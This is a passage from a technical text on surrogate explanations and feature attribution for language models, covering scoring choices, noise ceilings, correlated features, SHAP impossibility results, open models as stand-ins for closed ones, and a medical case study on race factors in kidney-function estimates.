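The log-odds of a label capture the target's whole decision if all it does is pick that label. But if the target writes 200 words of reasoning and ends with "high risk", the log-odds of "high risk" capture only the ending, so an input sentence that changed all the reasons but not the verdict would get a weight of zero.

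The likelihood of the original answer covers every word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log probability over the answer's $\ell$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original answer and $x$ is the masked input. The average weights all tokens equally. Suppose removing one sentence cuts the probability of a single token, the dose of a drug, from 0.9 to 0.01. In a 200-token answer, the score falls by 0.02. Suppose removing another sentence only makes the wording slightly less natural, lowering the probability of every token from 0.9 to 0.85. The score then falls by 0.06, so the sentence that affected the style gets more credit than the one that determined the dose.

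The formula also conditions each token on the earlier tokens of the original answer. If the answer names a city twice, the first mention makes the second easy to predict, even after the investigator has removed the source that named the city. And the investigator can't tell from a low likelihood what the model would write instead, which could be a paraphrase or a contradiction.

With text-only access, the investigator has to compare the target's new answers with the original. One common measure turns both answers into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Another, BERTScore, compares the answers token by token. Both can miss a small change that matters, such as an added "not" or a different number. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another is better suited to catching contradictions. But a vague new answer may follow from a detailed original, so testing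 only in that direction can miss what the new answer leaves out.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed attributions with several of these scores and compared the rankings. Rankings from likelihood clearly differed from the rest, and agreement between any two scores varied with the task and model. Likelihood did well even when evaluated with another score, so they recommend it where available. Among the text-only scores, BERTScore came closest to likelihood. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more people thought that BERTScore explained the model better than likelihood did. As they acknowledge, the survey measures perception, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The models in these experiments were small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters.

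Splitting a long answer into separate claims avoids some of the averaging. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, has a language model list the answer's key points and judge how well each source supports each point. It computes Shapley values from those judgments, so it doesn't need to judge a new answer for every set of sources. But this is corroborative attribution, which measures support rather than influence, so a source that misled the model could get little credit. An investigator can measure influence by scoring the likelihood of one claim at a time instead.

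### Random variation in the answers

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and different scores. Suppose that the target's average score varies across masks with a variance of 4, and that repeated answers to any one masked prompt vary around their average with a variance of 1. The best a surrogate can do is predict each average exactly, and it still misses the random part. Its R² on single answers is then $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. In general, when the investigator averages $m$ answers per mask, the ceiling is

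$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/m}$$

For ten answers this is $4/4.1$, or about 0.98.

Now take an additive surrogate that also misses interactions with a variance of 1:

| Answers averaged per mask | R² of a perfect surrogate | R² of the additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.75 |

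With only one answer per mask, an R² of 0.60 could come from noise, missing interactions or both. Repeating the same prompt separates the two causes, because the surrogate doesn't affect how much the answers to an unchanged prompt vary. Here the surrogate's average squared error on new masks is 2, of which noise, measured from the repeats, accounts for 1. The other 1 must come from missing interactions, provided that the investigator used enough masks to estimate the weights accurately. Noise may be greater for some masks than for others, so the repeats should cover a range of masks.

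If every mask has the same number of answers, least squares gives the same weights whether the investigator fits individual answers or their averages. Only the R² changes, and its ceiling is lower for individual answers. Han and colleagues fitted their regressions to individual answers, so the lower ceiling applies to any R² they compute on those answers.

Randomness also breaks the guarantee that Shapley values add up to the difference between the full and empty scores, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP*. The score of every other mask appears in the sum with both a plus and a minus sign, and it cancels out only if it is the same number both times. In the earlier two-sentence example, the full score was 4 and sentence A alone scored 2. If a second query for A alone returned 1.6, the two Shapley values could add up to 4.2 instead of 4.

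Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing one answer per mask and reusing it. They warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. It can also make noise look like interactions. In a six-word review, independent noise in the 64 stored scores spreads evenly over the 64 Fourier coefficients, 57 of which belong to interactions. Averaging several answers per mask before storing the result keeps the guarantee and reduces the noise, but each extra answer requires another query for every mask.

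### Inputs unlike those used for the fit

A surrogate with a high R² on new masks may still fail on a different kind of input. In the "never fails" example, the best surrogate at $p = 0.1$ has an R² of 0.55 on texts masked at that rate. On texts masked at $p = 0.9$, its R² is about −7, because it predicts a clearly negative score for the full phrase.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar failures inside small language models. They simplified the internal vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, rather than fitting surrogates to outputs, and checked whether the simplified model still made the same predictions. Their first models learned to close nested brackets of 20 types. With the vectors cut to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original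 on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original still scored almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplified vectors seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer detail that the original needed for new patterns.

A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the model draw on only one earlier token, and the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. An investigator relying on it would have overestimated the original's performance on those brackets.

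In a second experiment, the models predicted the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified and original models agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference. The largest gaps came when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component cut agreement on those predictions to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

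These models were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later work has mostly responded to the finding by calling for better tests. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, warns that checking an explanation only on the kind of data used to produce it can make researchers think they understand a model when they don't. It proposes changing the data so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. In the earlier bank example, this would mean testing a postcode rule on applicants whose postcodes no longer correlate with their incomes.

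*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the proxy fidelity problem, in which a stand-in matches the original's outputs but may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. It is more dangerous when the stand-in lacks a mechanism that the original has. Finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, for example, does not show that the original has none. The review suggests testing whether the stand-in's parts correspond to causes inside the original, which is impossible with text-only access.

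Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) uses small open language models to produce explanations for expensive ones. On six tasks, explanations computed from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached over 90% fidelity to those computed from GPT-4o. Fidelity here means agreement between explanations, so both sets could share errors introduced by the explanation method. The paper's method also screens the small models before relying on them, which is sensible because agreement in the code experiment varied so much from one kind of prediction to another.

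## Why a surrogate that predicts well can still credit the wrong features

Suppose that in one clinic's records, every patient with diagnosed hypertension takes blood-pressure tablets and nobody else does. An investigator describes these patients to a language model, asks for risk scores, and wants to know what drives them. Let $x_1$ be 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for the others, let $x_2$ do the same for the tablets, and suppose that the model responds only to the diagnosis, with a score of $2x_1$. The investigator could fit any of these surrogates:

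$$g(x) = w\,x_1 + (2 - w)\,x_2$$

Since $x_1 = x_2$ for every patient, $g$ equals the target's score and $R^2$ is 1 whatever $w$ is. With $w = 2$, the diagnosis gets all the credit. With $w = 0$, the tablets get it, although the target does not use them. With $w = 5$, the tablets get a weight of −3, as if they protected the patient.

Testing on new patients from the same clinic cannot reveal the mistake, because the two features also occur together in their records. The fitting method therefore determines $w$. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, gives $w = 1$ and splits the credit evenly. LASSO penalises $|w| + |2 - w|$, which is 2 for every $w$ from 0 to 2, so the value it returns depends on details of the software.

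A surrogate can predict well using the wrong feature even if that feature isn't perfectly correlated with the right one. If their correlation is $\rho$, the best surrogate that uses only the wrong feature has an $R^2$ of $\rho^2$. For a correlation of 0.99, that is 0.98, which is close enough to 1 that few investigators would worry about the difference.

To separate the two features, the investigator needs patients who have one without the other. If each feature occurred independently in half of the patients, the surrogate $2x_2$ would have an $R^2$ of −1. An investigator who writes the inputs can create such patients, and random masks do the same for text because they keep or remove each sentence independently. But with too few masks, different sets of weights can still fit equally well. In the earlier Antarctica example, infinitely many sets of weights for the 98 sentences match the 32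 scores exactly.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study a related problem, which is that feature rankings can change when a model is retrained on the same data. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrainings, and decisive about every pair of features. If two equally good models rank a pair in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't be stable.

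Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and reporting a tie for features that the data cannot separate. For a surrogate, the average can still be wrong, because the surrogate explains a single target, which either uses the tablets or doesn't. Averaging the surrogates with $w = 2$ and $w = 0$ gives each feature a weight of 1, which overstates the tablets and understates the diagnosis. Reporting a tie is still useful because it warns readers that the data cannot separate the two features.

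### Equal labels, different attributions

Accurate models can also rank features differently when no feature duplicates another. Thackshanaramana B trained five types of model on each of 24 tabular datasets, which ranged from medical records to chess endgames. Four of the types combine decision trees, and the fifth is logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. Thackshanaramana B then compared the SHAP feature rankings of each pair of models, using only the test cases on which all five models gave the same yes/no answer (about 68%). In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

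The disagreements often affected the features people look at first. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. For criminal defendants whom both XGBoost (one of the tree models) and logistic regression labelled as high-risk, XGBoost ranked prior convictions first and logistic regression ranked age first. A defendant who asked for the main reason would get a different answer depending on which model the court used.

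The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana B concludes that the main cause is the *hypothesis class*, the set of functions a type of model can represent. A controlled experiment on 20 datasets seems to support this. XGBoost and logistic regression, trained on identical data, had an average correlation of 0.37, whereas two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so if this experiment used those settings, as the main study did, the second model was a copy of the first. The comparisons across classes also used a different SHAP algorithm for each class, and the two algorithms can treat correlated features differently. Neural networks fit the theory less well, since pairs of them disagreed substantially in 34.4%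 of comparisons, not far below the 40% to 49% for pairs from different classes. Thackshanaramana B acknowledges this as a limitation.

Thackshanaramana B also offers a theorem for cases where the true relationship behind the data contains an interaction. A linear model's SHAP values cannot reflect the interaction. A tree model can learn it, and the SHAP value of one feature then varies with the other feature in the interaction. According to the theorem, tree models agree with each other more than they agree with linear models, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows.

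To show that tree models agree with each other, Thackshanaramana B argues that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the inputs. Two models that compute the same function therefore have the same SHAP values, however they are built. This limits what the result means, because it must also hold for a tree model and a linear model. If they gave the same score to every input, their SHAP values would be identical and there would be no gap to explain.

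The gap is possible because "equal predictions" means equal labels in this study, and equal labels can come from different scores. Take two models that approve a loan if the score is above 0.6. Model A's score is 0.5 for a high income plus 0.3 for having no debts, and model B's score swaps the two numbers:

| High income | No debts | Score A | Score B | Decision of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
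| no | no | 0 | 0 | reject |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.3 | reject |
| no | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | reject |
| yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | approve |

Models A and B always make the same decisions, but they credit the features differently. Suppose half of all applicants have each advantage, independently of the other. For an approved applicant, the SHAP values are then 0.25 for income and 0.15 for having no debts under model A, and the reverse under model B. Both scores are linear with no interactions, so two models can disagree this way even when they belong to the same hypothesis class. An investigator who used model B as a surrogate for model A and checked only the labels would report 100% fidelity. Comparing the scores gives an $R^2$ of 0.76, which at least shows that the surrogate doesn't fully match model A.

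Two models are guaranteed to have the same SHAP values only if their scores match on every input used in the calculation. SHAP often combines one person's feature values with other people's, which can create a patient who takes the tablets without having the diagnosis. The surrogates $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ agree on every real patient in the clinic but not on this artificial one, so their SHAP values differ.

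A gap could also remain when the true relationship has no interactions, although the theorem implies that it would disappear. Trees can learn curved effects of single features, which a straight line cannot fit.

All of this evidence comes from tabular data. Thackshanaramana B suspects that the result extends to language models but has not tested this. The five models also learned independently from the same data. A surrogate is instead fitted to its target's scores, so it has a better chance of matching its target.

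The study suggests an easy check, which is to fit several types of surrogate and compare their rankings. When the rankings of four models had an average correlation above 0.7 on a case, the fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. But agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right. Ridge regressions fitted to ten different samples of the clinic's patients would all make the same mistake of splitting the credit evenly.

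### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive SHAP value doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature is irrelevant, although people often read SHAP values this way. The result holds even for attributions computed from the target itself, so a perfect surrogate would have the same problem.

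Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is *linear* if it treats the parts of a sum separately. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the attribution of feature $j$ must be what it would be if $f_j$ were the whole model. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for models whose slopes the investigator can compute. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to $x$ and multiplies each feature's total change by the average slope along the way:

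$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

(The word "complete" has a different meaning in the work of Caraker and colleagues, who use it for a ranking that leaves no ties. They also describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has to decide whether a small increase in feature $j$ would raise or lower the output. Let $a$ be that person's lowest chance of being right across all the models in which the output rises, and let $b$ be the lowest chance across those in which it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

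$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to distinguishing any other two local behaviours, such as a feature mattering and not mattering.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Completeness makes the attribution $f(1) - f(0)$, so it depends only on the outputs at those two points. Suppose two models both output −1 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Both get an attribution of 2, even if the first model's output is still rising at the input while the second's has overshot 1 and is falling back through it. Increasing the feature slightly would then raise the first output and lower the second. A third model's output could start at 1, dip, and climb steeply back to 1 at the input. Its attribution is zero, although small changes in the feature near the input change the output a lot.

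The example extends to any number of features because, when the models depend only on feature $j$, linearity gives that feature the same attribution as before. The theorem requires that the models under consideration include such bent lines and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the first condition, and ordinary datasets usually meet the second.

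A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often real models behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether someone could tell from the attributions which direction to change a feature in and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which use only inputs near the one being explained, did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

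This is strong evidence against one way of reading SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues give a worrying example from medicine, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on measured survival. But the theorem doesn't condemn every use:

- SHAP values do correctly divide the gap between an output and the average output, by the rule that defines them. The trouble starts when someone uses them to predict what would happen after a small change.
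- The bound covers all models in a rich class. If the target is known to be linear, the attributions describe its behaviour exactly.
- Gradients reliably answer questions about very small changes, and they aren't complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.
- The proof needs features with a range of nearby values. A masked word is either present or absent, so the theorem does not cover it directly. The earlier exclusive-or example is a reminder that masked text has a similar problem, since both words got a Shapley value of zero although removing either one reversed the answer.

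Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the exact question and querying the model about it. Suppose that changing a feature by one unit can change the output by at most $L$, and that an investigator wants to know whether changes of up to $\delta$ in the feature can move the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. Trying $n$ random values detects such an effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

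and never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features it is roughly 20,000 queries. For one sentence in a prompt, the direct test is much simpler: delete the sentence and see how the score changes.

### When one language model stands in for another

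Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used this deletion test to find out whether open language models can explain closed ones. Researchers can examine the internals of an open model, so they would like its explanations to carry over to commercial models. The open model is not a surrogate in the usual sense, because nobody fits it to the target and it is too complex to read. But it raises the same question of whether two models give similar answers for similar reasons.

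The comparison covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not return word probabilities. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the evidence. The output score is the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false".

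For the attributions, they removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, including its instructions and its question, and put each sentence back before removing the next. This is called *leave-one-out*. A sentence's attribution is the score of the full prompt minus the score without that sentence:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

If the full prompt scores 3 and removing a sentence lowers the score to 1, the sentence gets an attribution of 2. The procedure produced 27,516 attributions per model.

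They measured agreement by $r^2$, the squared correlation between two models' numbers. Unlike $R^2$, it is unaffected by differences in scale or direction. If one model's scores are always twice another's, $r^2$ is still 1. The surrogate from the film-review example that predicted the right numbers in reverse order had an $R^2$ of −3, but its $r^2$ would also be 1.

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for sentence attributions, and predictions agreed better than attributions in every pair. For attributions computed by removing single words, the median was only 0.168. Random variation between runs explains very little of the lower agreement on attributions. When all the models were run five more times, noise alone would have allowed an attribution $r^2$ of 0.91 even for the noisiest pair.

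Chlenski and colleagues show that comparing how well two models agree on predictions with how well they agree on attributions favours predictions. A gap between the two therefore doesn't by itself show that the models reach the same answers for different reasons. Suppose two models each give scores of around +5 when the correct answer is "true" and around −5 when it is "false", with independent random variation of variance 1. Over all the questions, $r^2$ between their scores is about 0.92, but among the "true" questions alone it is zero, because the models share nothing except the answer. Attributions don't get this boost, since each one is the difference between two scores for the same question, and whatever the answer adds to both scores cancels out.

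They therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| Questions included | Median r² for predictions | Median r² for sentence attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

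The gap nearly closes once the answer is fixed, and it reverses on questions that both models get right. The reversal may partly reflect the narrower range of scores, since keeping only those on the correct side of zero tends to lower a correlation. Still, the table undermines the idea that attributions are always harder to carry over than predictions. Agreement on attributions is modest, however. For a typical pair, less than half of the variation in one model's sentence effects can be predicted from the other's.

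Some of that agreement has little to do with the content of the passage. Deleting the question moves most models away from whatever answer they gave, so two models can agree about that sentence without using the same evidence. To measure this, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where each model had given the same answer. The shuffled attributions still had an $r^2$ of 0.175 with the other model's. For sentences in the passage, $r^2$ fell from 0.404 with the real attributions to 0.017 with the shuffled ones, so models do share some evidence.

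Pairs of models that agreed more on predictions almost always agreed more on attributions too, with a rank correlation of 0.94. An investigator choosing a stand-in from several open models can therefore reasonably pick the one whose answers are closest to the target's, but the resulting $r^2$ does not measure how good the explanations are.

How well a stand-in works also varies from question to question. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most on one sentence of the passage, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other questions. Picking a sentence at random would find GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time on the first group, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would find it 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in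 its answer did not help predict where the two models would agree.

Researchers use open models because they can look inside them, and they often look at *attention weights*, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Averaged over the whole network, these weights were very similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. Yet one model's attention weights were almost useless for predicting another model's attributions, with a median $r^2$ of 0.002. Part of the reason is that attention weights are never negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer towards "true" or "false". Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the size of each effect, ignoring its direction. The $r^2$ rose to 0.20 over all sentences, but it was only about 0.14 for sentences in the passage, and some of that came from longer sentences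 getting more attention. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same sentences.

Leave-one-out can also miss relevant sentences. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so both get an attribution of zero. Two models could have the same zero attributions even if one used only the first sentence's fact and the other combined both. The results also come from short classification answers, where one number can represent the whole output.

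### Why another study reports over 90% fidelity

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* reports much better results from the same kind of substitution. Explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions with LIME, using 1,000 altered versions of each question, takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. Sending those queries to a small open model instead cut the cost to 9.5% of the original, with the fidelity of over 90% mentioned earlier.

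Fidelity in this paper is not agreement between the two models' attributions. The procedure fits a LIME surrogate to the small model's outputs and counts how often the surrogate predicts GPT-4o's label on altered versions of the question. It then compares this accuracy with that of a LIME surrogate fitted to GPT-4o itself. The 90% is the ratio of the two:

| Task | Accuracy if fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy if fitted to GPT-4o | Ratio |
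|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 70.9% | 78.4% | 90% |

On full film reviews, a result of 90% means the surrogate got GPT-4o's label wrong on 29% of the altered texts. The surrogate fitted to GPT-4o itself was wrong on 22%, so much of the error comes from LIME rather than the substitution.

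A high ratio is also weak evidence about which words deserve the credit. Suppose GPT-4o still answers "positive" for 85% of the altered versions of a review. A surrogate that gives every word a weight of zero and always predicts "positive" is then right 85% of the time. If the surrogate fitted to GPT-4o is right 92% of the time, the zero-weight surrogate has a relative fidelity of about 92% (85/92), even though it credits no word at all. The loan example shows the same weakness, since two models with identical labels had opposite rankings. A fidelity of 90% is therefore compatible with the $r^2$ of 0.451 that Chlenski and colleagues found for the sizes of sentence effects.

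The two studies also differ in which cases they count. Chlenski and colleagues' headline figures include every question with usable scores, whether or not the models agree on the answer. The proxy method screens its cases twice:

1. Before using a small model on a task, it samples up to 50 inputs on which the small model and the target give the same answer. It computes both explanations for each input and applies a statistical test of whether the small model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own.
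2. For each new input, it asks both models for their answer. If the answers differ, it discards the small model and pays for an explanation from the target.

The second check makes a large difference on hard questions. On high-school chemistry, LIME surrogates fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B predicted 58.6% of GPT-4o's labels across all questions and 73.4% on questions where the two models' answers matched. Surrogates fitted to GPT-4o itself predicted 80.4% across all questions. Chlenski and colleagues also found that the median $r^2$ for attributions rose from 0.451 to 0.586 on questions that both models answered correctly. But matching answers are a weak guarantee, and their result for Qwen and GPT-4o suggests a stricter screen, relying on the small model mainly when its answer depends heavily on one sentence.

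Screening also affects the cost. The 90.5% saving is an average for GPT-4o over several tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, the best small model saved only about 80%, because the models disagreed more often and more of the explanations had to come from GPT-4o.

The most convincing evidence for the proxy method comes from two experiments that used the attributions to edit prompts. In the first, the researchers added misleading worked examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy recovered to 90.7% with attributions from a small model and 91.5% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 79.6% after random deletions. In the second, they dropped the examples with the lowest attributions to shorten prompts while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's original performance. Attributions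 from a small model achieved about 91% as much shortening as GPT-4o's own.

A method that predicted labels well but credited the wrong examples would have failed these tests. But the features were whole worked examples, and a method only had to get the sign or rough order of their effects right to pass. Chlenski and colleagues' results for sentences and single words suggest that a surrogate becomes less reliable as the features get smaller.

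## Testing a surrogate: the example of medical estimates

Han and colleagues' medical study is well suited to testing a surrogate explanation because they published their regression weights, sample prompts and the answers they collected. The study's three language models are old, though. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists October 2025 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the study's version of GPT-4. Researchers can still run tests that need only the published answers, but most tests that need new ones will require a newer model.

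In the cardiovascular experiment, Han and colleagues fitted one linear regression per model to its risk estimates for 20,000 simulated patients, with ten estimates per patient. Here are some of the weights, in percentage points of risk:

| Risk factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of age | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
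| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Current smoking | 5.4 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

If these weights are facts about the language models, GPT-4 treats diabetes as three times as dangerous as Gemini does.

Han and colleagues also ran SHAP on the regressions, which only multiplies each weight by the patient's distance from an average, so the result depends on which group the average comes from. Half of the simulated patients have diabetes, and compared with their average, having diabetes contributes 7.3 points to the GPT-4 surrogate's prediction for a patient. The contribution rises to 13.9 points when the average comes from UK Biobank, the British health study that Han and colleagues used for evaluation, because only 4.5% of the people in it have diabetes.

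The study's supplement reports R² values from 0.683 to 0.876 for the three regressions but does not identify which value belongs to which model. Confidence intervals widen as a regression's errors grow, and the intervals for diabetes imply a typical error of about 6.2 percentage points for GPT-4, 4.6 for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini. The lowest R² is therefore probably Gemini's. The typical error of Gemini's regression is larger than its weight for diabetes, although part of that error is random variation in the answers.

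One sample prompt describes a 64-year-old non-smoker with abnormal blood fats and a family history of heart disease, but no diabetes, hypertension or kidney disease. The three sample answers are all 9.5%, from a model the supplement doesn't name. The surrogate's published weights predict about 20% for GPT-4, 16% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, so it overestimates the answer whichever model gave it. For a healthy 40-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 120/80 and normal blood tests, the GPT-4 weights give a risk of about −11%, which is impossible.

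### Race and kidney function

The study's most important finding comes from the kidney experiment. Until recently, the standard clinical formula used race as well as age, sex and creatinine level. Han and colleagues gave the models all four variables for simulated patients and fitted a regression with the same form as that formula:

$$\text{filtration rate} = \mu \cdot \min(s/\kappa,\,1)^{\beta_1} \cdot \max(s/\kappa,\,1)^{\beta_2} \cdot \gamma^{\,\text{age}} \cdot \delta^{\,\text{female}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\,\text{Black}}$$

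Here $s$ is the creatinine level and $\kappa$ is a threshold that differs between men and women. The exponents "female" and "Black" are 1 or 0, so describing a Black patient instead of a White one in the prompt multiplies the estimate by $\varepsilon$.

| Source of the estimate | Race factor $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 2009 clinical formula | 1.159 |
| 2021 clinical formula | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
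| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

The 2021 formula dropped race because the adjustment had no scientific basis. GPT-4's factor is almost the same as the discarded one, and Claude's is larger. A rate below 60 is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease. If Claude's estimate for a White patient is 55, the surrogate implies an estimate of about 67 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level. The higher estimate could delay a diagnosis.

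Han and colleagues argue that a few answers from a language model can hint at such a bias but can't measure it, whereas a surrogate estimates its size with a confidence interval. They propose using surrogates to flag possible inaccuracies and bias, but caution that a surrogate can miss a bias if the investigator chooses the wrong variables or too simple a regression. They present the experiments as a proof of concept and did not assess whether each weight is medically appropriate.

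### Predicting patients and matching the model

Han and colleagues tested the GPT-4 surrogate for cardiovascular risk on 357,113 people in UK Biobank, 6.4% of whom had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The surrogate's C-index was 0.736. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the person who fell ill sooner had the higher predicted risk, so guessing gives 0.5. Two established clinical risk scores reached 0.727 and 0.720. Han and colleagues take this result as confirmation that the surrogate is relevant for interpretability as well as prediction.

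The C-index is good evidence that the weights are medically sensible, but it gives very little evidence of whether they match GPT-4. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every weight would leave it unchanged, even though the surrogate would then understate the effect of every risk factor on GPT-4's answers by half. The C-index also doesn't reflect the fact that the actual surrogate predicts an average risk of 13.7%, about twice the true rate.

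In a further experiment, on stroke risk, the surrogates for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had nearly identical C-indices (0.711, 0.713 and 0.712) but different weights. Atrial fibrillation adds 4.0 points to the risk in the GPT-4 surrogate and 9.8 in the Claude surrogate, while diabetes adds 7.3 points in the GPT-4 surrogate and 2.5 in the Gemini surrogate. Judged by the C-index alone, the Claude surrogate's weights would explain GPT-4 as well as the GPT-4 surrogate's weights do.

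Fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy about the world either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the *linearity score* of a model as the R² between its outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. The R² values in Han and colleagues' supplement are linearity scores in this sense, apart from the noise in the answers. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and compared it with two linear models:

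| Model | R² with the network's outputs | R² with the actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear regression fitted to the actual costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicts costs worse than an ordinary regression fitted without those outputs. The 8% it misses contains everything that made the network better than a linear model.

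The surrogate's deficit may be unusually large. If all the figures come from the same data, the gap of 0.11 between the two linear models is the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have predicted, out of a total error of 0.13. More training would usually remove most of that error, so the surrogate of a better-trained network should score close to 0.78. It would still have none of the network's advantage over a linear model.

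In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10%, with a fidelity of about 0.65 in both. It predicted actual prices clearly less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the top 10%, where the network itself had become less reliable.

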